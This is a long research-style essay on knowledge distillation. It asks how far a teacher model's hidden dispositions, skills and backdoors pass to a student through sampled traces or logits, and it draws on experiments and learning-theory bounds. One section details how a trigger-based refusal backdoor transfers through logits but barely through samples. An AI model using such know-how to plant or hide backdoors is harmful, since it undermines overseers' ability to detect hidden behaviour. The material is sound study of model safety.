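More traces would fix the sampling problem in this example. Ten thousand traces contain 30 million positions, where the word should appear about 30,000 times with the disposition and 3,000 times without it. But suppose the change occurs only in a rare context, such as questions about one company, which accounts for one position in 100,000. Then only 300 positions matter, and the expected counts fall to 0.3 and 0.03. The teacher's logits would still show the tenfold rise at all 300 positions.

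### An arbitrary function and a familiar skill

Dubiński and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data on a task that was entirely new to the student. They built a small neural network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. This function could not have appeared in any language model's pretraining data. They fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 50,000 examples of the function's inputs and outputs. The teacher then extended lists of words and answered general instructions. They removed every text that contained digits or words from the task, which left 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers. They then trained students on these texts for 20 epochs, starting from the same base model as the teacher.

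One student was trained on the teacher's top 32 probabilities, also with forbidden tokens removed, and another was trained on the sampled tokens with the same settings. Each model was scored by $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in the network's outputs that its predictions explain. Always guessing the average output scores 0. The teacher scored 0.92, the student trained on probabilities 0.38, and the student trained on samples 0.00.

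The score of 0.38 is the best of three results. For the other two random networks, the students trained on probabilities scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below a linear fit to each network's own inputs and outputs (0.27 and 0.26). The linear fit for the first network scored 0.27, so only the first network's student clearly did better than the linear fit. The student trained on samples learned the form of the answer but not its content. All of its replies to the task consisted of four whole numbers, as did those of the student trained on probabilities, compared with 0.1% of the untrained model's replies.

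Training on samples alone worked much better for letter counting. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's sampled answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the untuned model's answers to the same prompts stayed at 26.6%. When they applied LoRA (which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights) only to the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%.

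Letter counting transferred with 11,000 sampled answers, but 260,000 sampled texts were not enough for the random network. Dubiński and colleagues describe counting as an existing ability that the training strengthened. The results may differ because samples are enough to strengthen an ability the student already has, but too noisy to specify an arbitrary function. The experiments don't establish this, and the two tasks also differed in their data and training settings. Changing which layers to train added 15.7 points of accuracy, nearly as much as the original transfer (16.8 points), although the student learned from 11,000 sampled answers in both cases.

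Both of these are skills. The French response to female names is the best comparison in the same work for a disposition. The students that reached 23.5% had learned it from probabilities on about 90,000 number lists. Another student learned it from sampled tokens alone but needed 4.5 million lists. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples, reached 17.0% and fell back to 8.5% by the end of training.

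This is what we would expect if samples provide the same signal with more noise. The factor of 50 between the datasets is not a clean measure of that noise, because the experiments differed in other ways. The sampled lists came from a different teacher, which Dubiński and colleagues made by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and the student's LoRA settings were different. The 90,000 lists were also the half whose likelihood under the teacher most exceeded their likelihood under the untuned model. The students trained on probabilities went through their lists 16 times, for about 1.4 million training examples, so the amount of training differed much less than the number of distinct lists.

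### Why a backdoor and a benchmark behave differently

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the text fixed and changing only the targets. The researchers gave each teacher one of two hidden properties. They fine-tuned some teachers on a benchmark, either GPQA (graduate-level science questions) or ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and gave others a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. The teachers then answered 3,000 ordinary questions from Dolly, a public collection. Students from the Qwen and Gemma families trained either on the sampled answers or on the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at each position of the same answers.

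| Average over four students | Before training | Sampled answers | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the most effective trigger | 0.75% | 1.12% | 57.50% |
| Refusals over all four triggers | 2.19% | 1.31% | 31.03% |
| GPQA accuracy | 26.25% | 31.06% | 31.06% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 72.74% | 75.90% | 75.24% |

Students learned knowledge of the benchmarks about as well from samples as from logits, but they hardly picked up the backdoor from samples. When the training data was number lists instead, students trained on samples again scored no worse on GPQA than those trained on logits (29.42% against 28.15%).

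The exact tie on GPQA is a coincidence. The test has 198 questions, and each group of four students got 246 of its 792 attempts right, although the individual students' scores differed. Most results come from a single training run, but Mansurov and colleagues ran a useful control with the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B. Training it on sampled Dolly answers from a teacher that had not studied the benchmark left its GPQA score unchanged, while training it on answers from the teacher that had studied the benchmark raised its score by five points, or ten questions. When the teachers supplied number lists instead, the student's two scores differed by only three questions.

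Their explanation is that studying a benchmark changes the teacher's distribution at many positions, whereas a backdoor changes it only where the trigger is present. Even a large number of sampled answers would then contain little evidence of the backdoor. If this is right, it limits how much long traces can pass on, because a trace from a question without the trigger may add thousands of positions at which the backdoored teacher and a clean one would write the same thing.

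The backdoor must, however, have changed the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts too, by amounts too small to show up in 3,000 sampled answers. If those probabilities had been literally "untouched", students could not have learned the backdoor from the logits either. The most effective trigger consisted of three words that do occur in ordinary text ("name", "difference" and "many"), scattered through the prompt. But another trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", which presumably appears nowhere in the Dolly questions, and students trained on logits still refused 21.5% of prompts that contained it, compared with about 3.6% of prompts without it.

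Measurements of the refusal sentence show the same effect as the rare-token example, but for a whole sentence. On prompts without a trigger, the backdoored Qwen teacher gave the sentence an average log-probability of −0.27 nats per token, and the Gemma teacher gave it −0.49. The sentence is about twenty tokens long, so on a typical prompt its total probability is roughly one in 200 for Qwen and one in 20,000 for Gemma. A sample of 3,000 answers should therefore contain about 15 refusals from Qwen and probably none from Gemma, whereas the logits show the raised probability at the start of every answer.

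The refusal rates also understate what the samples passed on. Qwen3-1.7B's average log-probability for the refusal sentence on triggered prompts rose from −4.95 to −2.22 nats per token after training on sampled Dolly answers, and to −1.06 after training on logits. For Gemma-4B, the corresponding figures were −3.20, −1.38 and −0.58. Mansurov and colleagues report no clean-teacher control for this measure, so some of the rise may come simply from training on Dolly answers. But the students trained on samples may well have moved towards refusing without moving far enough to refuse. The GPQA test is more sensitive to small changes because it depends only on which of four letters the student gives the highest probability.

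Sampled text may therefore be able to transmit a conditional disposition, but a change that is faint in ordinary text probably needs many more samples. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 texts, while the student that learned from samples to answer female names in French had 4.5 million. Longer traces probably help only if they contain positions where the change occurs.

### More transfer from fewer probabilities

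Logits give the student both more information and a less noisy signal than samples do, so comparing the two cannot separate these effects. Tang and colleagues varied almost only the amount of information. They had Pythia-160M students continue ordinary text while a bear-loving teacher supplied its probabilities, and they computed the loss over only the $K$ tokens with the highest teacher probability at each position. Transfer was greatest when they kept between 5 and 30 tokens rather than all 50,304, so it did not keep growing with exposure.

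This is partly because the relevant tokens already ranked near the top of the teacher's distribution. Bear-related words appeared among this teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the untuned model's, even though the experimenters had screened the text itself for animals. When they removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss at $K=10$, transfer fell sharply, but not to zero. In a similar experiment with Pythia-160M as the teacher and the larger Pythia-410M as the student, almost no transfer remained.

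A logit-trained student can learn from the raised probability of "bear" even at positions where the text says something else. A sampled trace contains this information only if the teacher writes the animal's name, and a developer who filters out such traces removes it. Some of the advantage of logits in these experiments may therefore come from fairly direct evidence of the preference that doesn't appear in the text, rather than from subtle signs of it in unrelated tokens.

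The form of the loss may also explain why a small $K$ works so well. For the set $S_K$ of retained tokens, it is

$$L_K=\sum_{v\in S_K}p_T(v\mid h)\,\big[\log p_T(v\mid h)-\log p_S(v\mid h)\big]$$

Tang and colleagues did not rescale the retained probabilities to sum to one. If these probabilities sum to $m$, the student minimises the loss by giving each retained token the probability $p_T(v\mid h)/m$ and every other token zero. Suppose the top ten tokens hold 60% of the teacher's probability and "bear", one of the ten, has 3%. The student's target for "bear" is then 5%, so the truncated loss exaggerates the preference for "bear", along with the probability of every other retained token. At $K=1$, the target puts all the probability on the teacher's most likely token. All the students trained that way predicted ordinary text so badly that Tang and colleagues excluded them.

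The peak at 5 to 30 tokens shows that a student can acquire more of a disposition from a small part of the teacher's distribution than from all of it. How strongly the loss pushes on the relevant tokens can matter more than how many tokens it covers. The peak does not prove that the other 50,000 probabilities are useless or harmful, because truncation changes the target as well as how much of the distribution the student sees.

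The number of texts also had a weak effect. A few hundred distinct texts were enough for about 90% of the transfer in the on-policy runs with the full vocabulary. Each text in the main runs had at most 128 scored tokens, so 300 texts of that length would contain about as many positions as thirteen traces of 3,000 tokens. The variance argument makes this less surprising. When the student has the teacher's probabilities at each position, a second pass over the same text gives it another accurate signal, while a second pass over a sampled trace repeats the same sampling noise.

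Thirteen sampled traces might not do as well, but the result weakens the case for a link between exposure and transfer, even in the setting with the richest signal.

### On-policy distillation and the habit of thinking at length

Tang and colleagues' students wrote these texts themselves, so they learned the preference without reading any text that the teacher had sampled. In their main on-policy experiments, the loss at each position was the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's distribution instead of the teacher's:

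$$\sum_v p_S(v\mid h)\,\log\frac{p_S(v\mid h)}{p_T(v\mid h)}$$

Thinking Machines' token-by-token grading is the sampled version of this loss. Its average equals the full sum, as Tang and colleagues note, so here too sampling only adds noise.

Having the student write the text instead of the teacher does affect rare tokens. In the example of the word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the sampled version reflects the teacher's higher probability only when the student happens to write the word, which at first is about 0.3 times in 3,000 tokens. Computing the full sum removes this chance element, but the initial push on the word's raw score is still only about a quarter as strong as under the ordinary logit-level loss, because the student's own low probability now sets the weight.

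Adhinarta and colleagues found a case of a habit passing to a student in this way. They studied self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with some advantage. They mainly used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long stretch of thinking, depending on how the prompt is formatted. The student answered mathematics problems with thinking turned off. The teacher, the same model with thinking turned on, gave its next-token distribution at each position of the student's answer, and the student trained to match those distributions.

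In the published method that Adhinarta and colleagues tested, the teacher also sees a reference solution, which is meant to help the student indirectly. They removed the solution to check this. For Qwen3-8B with a thinking teacher, the student's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions still rose from 19.3% to 44.6% with the student's thinking turned off, and its answers grew from an average of 3,580 tokens to 15,493. With a non-thinking teacher, accuracy reached only 20.4% and answers averaged about 5,900 tokens at the best checkpoint. So the solution was not responsible for the gain. The student had learned to think at length even with thinking turned off.

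In 40% of its answers, the 8B student wrote a marker that closes a block of thinking, although the prompt had already closed that block. The untrained model never did this. In these answers, the student typically reasoned in the first person, reached a result, wrote the closing marker and then set out a tidy solution, as the model does with thinking turned on.

A student can learn to write long traces from the teacher's probabilities on short answers, presumably because the change builds up over training. At some position in a short answer, the thinking teacher gives a higher probability than the student does to a word that continues or questions the reasoning. Training makes the student a little more likely to write such a word, and when it does, the teacher's distributions on the new text favour more words of that kind. Each batch of answers is then somewhat longer than the last.

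The same happened at other sizes. With a thinking teacher and no solution, answers became 3.3 times as long for Qwen3-1.7B, 4.2 times for the 4B model and 5.8 times for the 14B model. With a non-thinking teacher, no model's answers doubled in length. Accuracy did not increase as much as length did, and the smallest model's average rose only from 10.1% to 12.3%.

These students trained on none of the teacher's sampled tokens, so the length of the teacher's traces cannot explain why they picked up the habit. They did train on the teacher's probabilities at thousands of positions, and the number of positions increased as their own answers got longer. Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B in the ordinary way, on finished solutions, and it reached 50.0% accuracy with answers of about 14,500 tokens. Sampled text can therefore produce the same habit, and in this case the student became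 slightly more accurate. The two runs differ in who wrote the text as well as in the loss, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the teacher's probabilities.

The Qwen students already had the habit in their weights and only had to use it in the other mode. Adhinarta and colleagues also tried a pair of models with separate weights, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as the student and Olmo-3-7B-Think, a thinking model from the same family, as the teacher. Without a reference solution, the student's answers grew from about 7,700 tokens to 14,700, and its accuracy rose from 37.0% to 52.2%. When the teacher was a frozen copy of the student, the student's accuracy reached 40.3% and its answers were about 8,400 tokens long.

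## What the theory of learning from whole sequences says about length

Training on a teacher's text gives a student the same average gradient as training on the teacher's probabilities, but only if the text was drawn at random from those probabilities. Developers often generate training text in other ways. The exposure premise assumes that every token of a trace is such a draw, so whether it holds depends on how the software picked the tokens.

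### The likeliest output is not a random draw

An early form of sequence-level distillation did without random draws. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a small translation model to match a large one on whole sentences, not just word by word. For a source sentence $s$, their objective was

$$L=-\sum_{t\in\mathcal T} q(t\mid s)\,\log p(t\mid s)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for a complete translation $t$, $p$ is the student's, and $\mathcal T$ contains every possible translation. No computer can evaluate this sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty words.

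They therefore replaced the teacher's distribution with a single output $\hat y$ near its mode (the most probable translation). They found $\hat y$ by beam search, which extends a few partial translations in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones after each word. The loss then becomes $-\log p(\hat y\mid s)$.

One output represents very little of the teacher's distribution. The output found with a beam of one had on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. Kim and Rush note that one could sample from the teacher instead, but training on the near-mode, an output close to the teacher's most probable one, worked well for them. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher and translated almost as well.

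Searching for the teacher's most likely output works for a skill like translation, but it can hide a disposition completely or greatly exaggerate it. Suppose a teacher needs an animal for an example, and a preference for owls raises the probability of "owl" from 10% to 30% while "dog" remains the most likely choice. Random draws would contain three times as many owls, but the most likely output would still contain a dog. If there are only two animals to choose from and the preference raises "owl" from 45% to 55%, the search would return a dog every time without the preference and an owl every time with it.

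Sampling at a low temperature has a milder version of the same effect. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\tau=0.5$, the power is 2. If a disposition turns an even choice between two words into 60 to 40, the divergence between the teacher with and without the disposition is 0.020 nats at $\tau=1$ and 0.076 at $\tau=0.5$. If the disposition instead raises an unlikely word from 1% to 2%, the same drop in temperature reduces the divergence from 0.0039 nats to 0.0003. Low temperatures therefore strengthen the evidence from close decisions but nearly erase the evidence from rare words.

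Many developers also keep only traces that end in a correct answer. Kim and Rush tried something similar when they took the 35 translations on the teacher's beam and trained the student on the one most like the human reference. Let $C$ be the event that the teacher's answer is correct. A text $y$ that passes the filter then has probability $P(y)/P(C)$, so its log-likelihood ratio becomes

$$\log\frac{P_1(y\mid C)}{P_0(y\mid C)}=\log\frac{P_1(y)}{P_0(y)}-\log\frac{P_1(C)}{P_0(C)}$$

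with $P_1$ for the teacher with the disposition and $P_0$ for the teacher without it. If the disposition does not affect how often the teacher is right, the last term is zero and each surviving trace is as much evidence as it was before.

Otherwise the filter changes the student's training data. If a teacher checks its work on half of its attempts and is right 90% of the time when it checks but 30% when it doesn't, 75% of the filtered traces contain a check. If another teacher gives up on a fifth of its attempts and always gets those wrong, the filtered traces contain no examples of giving up. Keeping only correct traces therefore overrepresents dispositions that help with the task and underrepresents those that hurt, whatever the length of the traces.

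### A guarantee that does not mention length

Now let the texts be honest random draws. The theory of imitation learning asks how many demonstrations a learner needs before it behaves like an expert that takes a series of actions. For a language model, the actions are tokens and the expert is the teacher. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed a learner that picks, from a set $\Pi$ of candidates, the one with the lowest total next-token loss on the demonstrations. If the expert is one of the candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

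$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star}\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $P^{\pi^\star}$ is the expert's distribution over whole trajectories (a prompt and everything the expert writes in reply) and $P^{\hat\pi}$ is the chosen candidate's. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates, $\delta$ is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept, and $n$ is the number of trajectories. The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ measures how far apart two distributions are:

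$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcomes in common. With a million candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 trajectories, the bound is 0.034, whether the trajectories are ten tokens long or ten thousand.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens in a trajectory because its proof treats each trajectory as a single object. The next-token losses add up to minus the log-probability of the whole dataset, so the learner picks the candidate that makes the dataset most probable. For a candidate at squared distance $h$ from the expert, the average of $\sqrt{P^{\pi}(y)/P^{\pi^\star}(y)}$ over trajectories $y$ from the expert is $1-h/2$. Over $n$ independent trajectories, the product of these square roots averages $(1-h/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nh/2}$. The candidate can be chosen over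 the expert only if this product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is also at most $e^{-nh/2}$. Adding up the chances for all candidates gives at most $|\Pi|e^{-nh/2}$, which equals $\delta$ when $h$ equals the bound.

Length could still affect the bound through $|\Pi|$. If a model had separate parameters for every position, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to length and the bound would get worse. Transformers use the same weights at every position, so $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow this way.

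The bound gives no reason to expect less error from longer examples. It is only an upper limit, so a sharper analysis might show an improvement, but not in every case. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with just two candidate policies in which any learner loses at least a constant times $H/n$ in expected reward, where $H$ is the number of steps and each step is worth at most 1. As a share of the largest possible reward, $H$, the loss is at least a constant divided by $n$, whatever the length.

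They also explain that, for losses that count wrong actions, longer trajectories need not reduce the error. A longer trajectory contains more information, which is the intuition behind the trace argument, but the actions within it depend on one another. In their experiments, they trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of a program that played the Atari game *Beamrider*, rescaling rewards so that length alone could not change the score. Longer demonstrations left the gap between imitator and expert about the same for the robot and narrowed it slightly for the game.

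The same bound implies that a teacher's disposition should reach the student, because the two can differ by at most $D_H$ in how often they show any behaviour. In the example with a million candidates, 1,000 trajectories bring the student within 18 percentage points of the teacher, and 10,000 bring it within 6. The bound applies to behaviour on the kind of prompt and in the kind of output used in training, so training on answers guarantees this only for dispositions that show in answers.

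A longer trace supplies more evidence, but it also gives the student more to match. The extra tokens are still useful, because a fixed limit on the distance over the whole text is stricter when the text is longer. If two models differ by the same small amount at every token, independently, their squared distance over the whole text grows roughly in proportion to length until it nears its maximum. A limit of 0.034 on the squared distance then allows about 0.0034 per token in a ten-token text, but only 0.0000034 per token in a text of ten thousand.

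### Nearly the same answers, different steps

If the student only has to get one fixed thing right, such as the final answer, the additional evidence can reduce the number of examples it needs. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, worked out by how much. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) They consider deterministic rules, each of which gives one trace and one answer for every question. For two rules $h_1$ and $h_2$ and a random question $x$, they define

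$$I(h_1,h_2)=-\log\Pr_x\big[h_1\text{ and }h_2\text{ give the same trace and the same answer}\big]$$

The CoT information at error level $\varepsilon$ is the smallest value of $I(h_\star,h)$, where $h_\star$ is the true rule and $h$ is any candidate that gets more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers wrong. A candidate with information $I$ fits one random example with probability $e^{-I}$ and fits all of $m$ examples with probability $e^{-mI}$. For a finite set $\mathcal H$ of candidates, it follows that

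$$m=\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+\log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples are enough. For a student that sees only answers, $\varepsilon$ takes the place of $I(\varepsilon)$. The information is never less than $\varepsilon$, because a candidate that must match the trace as well as the answer cannot fit more often. The ratio $I(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ is roughly the number of answers that one trace is worth.

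Suppose a student has to learn which years are leap years from random years between 1601 and 2000. Rule A counts every year divisible by 4. Rule B, the correct Gregorian rule, does the same but leaves out century years that are not divisible by 400. The two rules give different answers only for 1700, 1800 and 1900, which is 0.75% of the years. Suppose also that B's trace mentions centuries whenever the year is divisible by 4, while A's never does. The traces then differ for 100 of the 400 years, so the information is $-\log 0.75\approx 0.288$, against 0.0075 for the answers alone. If the teacher uses B, reducing the chance that A still fits to below 5% takes 11 traces, or 398 examples with answers alone.

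But suppose the teacher applies the century test silently. Both rules then produce the same trace, however detailed its division by 4, and the student again needs 398 examples. Altabaa and colleagues generalize this case to one where any way of writing traces can be paired with any rule for answers, so learning how the teacher writes reveals nothing about how it answers. They also describe a trace that records the rule's answers to $T$ independent questions, which is at least as informative as $T$ answers. Counting tokens gives about the right result in that case, for the same reason it works for tosses of a bent coin.

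A test of the theory used finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read a string and then accept or reject it. The trace is the list of states visited, and the answer is one bit. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that the student would need about 600 times fewer examples with traces than with answers alone. In simulations, learners that chose at random among the automata that fitted their data needed between 100 and 1,000 times fewer.

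In a second simulation, the rule produced each new bit from a weighted sum of the previous eight bits, and the sixteenth new bit was the answer. The theory predicted a sixfold gain, and the simulated gain was about fivefold. This trace had more steps than the automaton's but gave about a hundredth of the gain, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the size of the gain.

In the automaton experiment, longer strings helped because they took the machine through more of its transition table and so ruled out more wrong candidates. When Altabaa and colleagues kept the strings at ten symbols and revealed only the first few states, each further state they revealed eventually added less, and most of the information was in the early part of the trace.

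### When the reasoning gets longer

In other work on the same problem, length is the number of steps needed to reach the answer. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, consider a fixed rule that adds one token at a time for $T$ steps, with the last token as the answer. The student sees either all $T$ tokens or only the last one during training, and is tested only on the last one.

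For a finite set of candidate rules, their bound on the number of examples needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, with or without traces, and doesn't depend on $T$. The complexity of an infinite set is usually expressed as its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For infinite sets, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $T$ with answers alone, but grows no faster than $\log T$ with traces. For some sets of rules with VC dimension 10 and reasoning of 1,000 steps, a student given fewer than 5,000 answers without traces can still get at least a quarter of new questions wrong, with a probability of at least 80%.

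Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the logarithm. If the VC dimension is finite, there is a bound for students that see traces that does not depend on $T$ at all. For students that see only answers, they showed that almost any growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some set of rules. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, set the student a harder test, in which one wrong token makes the whole trace wrong. The number of examples needed is still at most proportional to

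$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the rule for a single step. The dependence on $d$ is the best possible in the worst case, since a trace of one token is a special case of the problem.

In these results, a long trace is no more valuable than a short one. Its advantage over the answer can still grow with $T$, because the answer becomes harder to learn from when a student without the trace has to infer more hidden steps.

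That difficulty is typical of skills. A preference for some brand directly determines what the teacher recommends, so long reasoning doesn't make it harder to see in the recommendation. A habit of checking each step is more like the hidden rule, because the answer may show little sign of it.

### One distance, two questions

Foster and colleagues find that length makes no difference to the guarantee, while Altabaa and colleagues find that traces can be worth hundreds of answers. Both results rest on the same quantity. For deterministic rules, the squared Hellinger distance between two rules is twice the probability that their outputs differ, so

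$$I(h_1,h_2)=-\log\Big(1-\tfrac12 D_H^2\Big)$$

with the distance taken over whole outputs, trace included. The first result says how closely the student's whole output will match the teacher's after $n$ examples. The second says what a close match on the whole output implies about the answer. In the leap-year example, a student that used rule A would differ from the teacher on a quarter of its traces. It cannot come within, say, 10% of the teacher's traces without giving up rule A, and its rare wrong answers disappear as well.

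A disposition is also one fixed thing to learn, so the second question applies. For models that sample their tokens, the right-hand side of the formula still measures how fast evidence accumulates, and for small differences it is about a quarter of the KL divergence. If the KL divergence is again a constant 0.001 nats per token, independent at each position, the right-hand side is 0.75 for a 3,000-token trace and 0.00125 for a five-token answer. It then takes 4 traces or about 2,400 answers to leave less than a 5% chance that a rival without the disposition fits the data better. With a million such rivals, it takes 23 traces or about 13,450 answers.

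This is the theory's best support for the trace argument, since the number of examples needed falls in proportion to their length. But it depends on the constant rate, and the advantage disappears in large datasets. With 50,000 examples, an ideal learner would have identified the disposition long before the end, whether or not the developer had kept the traces.

The factor of 100 to 1,000 also depends heavily on determinism. A deterministic rule gives one trace per question, so a single mismatch eliminates a candidate. A language model can write many different traces for the same question, so an unexpected token only makes a candidate less likely. Foster and colleagues show that this randomness makes imitation harder. The learner's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when the expert is deterministic, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ in the worst case when the expert acts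 at random.

### From the theory to dispositions

The main guarantees assume that the set of candidates contains the teacher. Foster and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert. A smaller student, or one that trains only LoRA matrices, may be unable to reproduce the teacher's distribution, and length can then do harm. For a learner that counts wrong actions, the error bound includes the best available candidate's per-step error multiplied by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues also give a bound without this factor, but it requires some candidate to be close to the expert over whole trajectories, which is unlikely for a long trace if there is a small mismatch at every token.

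Altabaa and colleagues describe an extreme case in which at least one candidate gets every answer right but no candidate can reproduce any of the traces. All candidates then do equally badly on the traces, so a learner that scores trace and answer together has no basis for choosing among them. A learner that ignored the traces would still have the usual guarantee. A small student that trains on a large model's reasoning may face a milder version of this problem.

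Counting candidate rules also treats them all as equally likely, whereas a pretrained model favours some over others. Altabaa and colleagues analyse a learner that starts with a prior $p$ over rules and picks the most probable rule that fits the data. In their formula, $\log(1/p(h_\star))$ replaces $\log|\mathcal H|$, so the learner needs fewer examples for a rule with a higher prior probability. This would fit the contrast Dubiński and colleagues found between letter counting and an arbitrary function, though gradient descent may not behave like this learner.

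The most important assumption for dispositions is that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. A teacher's liking for a brand may never show in the algebra problems that the student trains on. Altabaa and colleagues extend their measure to cases where the two distributions differ. They take all the candidates that get more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the *test* questions wrong, and find the least information that *training* examples give against any of them. This quantity can be smaller than $\varepsilon$ or even zero, in which case no number of training examples is enough.

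Traces can also be far more useful than answers when the student is tested on different kinds of inputs from those it was trained on. Suppose the student in the leap-year example trains only on years from 1901 to 1999. Rules A and B give the same answer for every one of these years, so even from a million answers the student could not learn what to say about 1900. The traces still differ for the 24 years that are divisible by 4, and 11 traces are again enough. Altabaa and colleagues found something similar for automata. After training on strings of five symbols, the traces still provided fairly high information about behaviour on longer strings, because they had revealed the machine's transition table. If a disposition affects a teacher's reasoning on ordinary questions but its answers only on unusual ones, a student trained on ordinary questions could pick it up from the traces but not from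 the answers.

A disposition that affects neither the reasoning traces nor the final answers would not pass to the student. Foster and colleagues give an example in which one state would reveal which of two policies the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. A learner that can steer to that state and ask the expert what to do identifies the policy after a few episodes. A learner that only reads the expert's demonstrations can't use that state, however long the demonstrations are. A backdoor is similar if the training prompts never contain its trigger, though it may still slightly affect the teacher's responses to ordinary prompts, as it did in the teacher models that Mansurov and colleagues studied.

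## How the training objective weights a long trace

A real student starts from one set of weights and changes them in small steps, whereas an ideal learner picks whichever candidate best fits its data. Each step is based on the gradient of a loss over a batch of examples. Information about the teacher in a trace affects the student only through these gradients, so the effect of a trace depends on how the training software combines thousands of token losses into one number.

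### Three ways to average the loss

Take a batch of $B$ examples in which example $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, and let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss on its $t$-th token. The software can add up the losses, average them over all the tokens in the batch, or average them within each example first:

$$L_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t},\qquad L_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i},\qquad L_{\text{example}}=\frac1B\sum_i\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

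Suppose a batch contains one 3,000-token trace and one 200-token answer. Under the summed loss and the token average, every token has the same weight, so the trace has 94% of the total weight. Under the example average, the trace and the answer each have 50%, so a token in the answer has 15 times the weight of a token in the trace.

Liu and colleagues point out that a summed loss corresponds to the preference gap of the whole text, while a loss averaged over a text corresponds to its gap per token. At the made-up rate of 0.001 nats per token, a 3,000-token trace sums to 3 nats and a five-token answer to 0.005, a 600-fold difference. Averaging over each text removes that difference, because both then count as 0.001. A one-token answer that names a favoured brand still counts as 1.76.

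Developers choose between these losses for reasons unrelated to dispositions. *LongWriter* (2024), a paper on training models to write more than 10,000 words at a time, reports that averaging the loss by example gave too little weight to tokens in long outputs and made the model worse at long tasks, so it averaged by token instead. The choice can still affect a model's habits. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in the line of code that averages the loss, and one of them drifts towards concise answers.

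Some developers use a different average by accident. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes the token average as standard for fine-tuning, but found that several popular training programs computed it wrongly. These programs split a batch into mini-batches, average the loss within each and then average those averages. If every mini-batch contains a single example, this gives exactly the example average, as *Tulu 3* (2024) shows with two samples. Correcting this error alone raised a model's average benchmark score only from 48.3 to 49.1, which is within the variation between runs, so a developer could easily miss the error.

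The token average also removes most of the length advantage when traces and answers are in separate datasets, because it nearly equals the example average when all the examples in a batch are about the same length. Only the summed loss gives a batch of traces a much larger gradient than a batch of answers, and Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, largely cancels the difference. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so multiplying every loss by 600 barely changes the updates. In practice, a long trace outweighs a short answer mainly when both are in the same training run.

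Length still makes each example's signal more precise. If every token gives the same small push towards a disposition, plus independent noise, then an average over 3,000 tokens has about a twenty-fourth as much noise as an average over five. After the same number of steps, a student trained on traces and one trained on answers would move equally far on average, but the one trained on traces would move more steadily.

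### When a trace dilutes the answer

Suppose the disposition shows only in the final answer. The teacher reasons even-handedly about every product, then recommends the brand it favours in five tokens. If the developer trains on answers alone, those five tokens have all the weight. If the developer also trains on a 3,000-token trace before each answer, they have 5/3,005 of the weight in a token-averaged loss, or about 0.17%. The data contain the same evidence of the preference in both cases, but adding the trace reduces its weight by a factor of 601.

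Averaging the loss within each example doesn't prevent a long trace from diluting the answer's gradient, because the trace and the answer belong to the same example. Summing the loss keeps the answer's gradient at its original size, but the trace's gradients are added to it and Adam scales down the total. Adding traces can therefore weaken the transfer of a disposition that shows only in answers. Similar dilution may also be why padding reduced transfer in the number lists Tang and colleagues built.

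The 0.17% is a share of the tokens, but some tokens change the student much more than others. A token the student already predicts with high probability produces almost no gradient. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that a small tail of high-loss tokens provides most of the signal when a model trains on long traces, and that the most frequent of these tokens mark logical transitions. If only a tenth of the trace's tokens contribute noticeably and all five answer tokens do, the answer's share of the training signal is about 1.6%. But if the trace ends by stating the answer, the student can copy it, and the share may be well below 0.17%.

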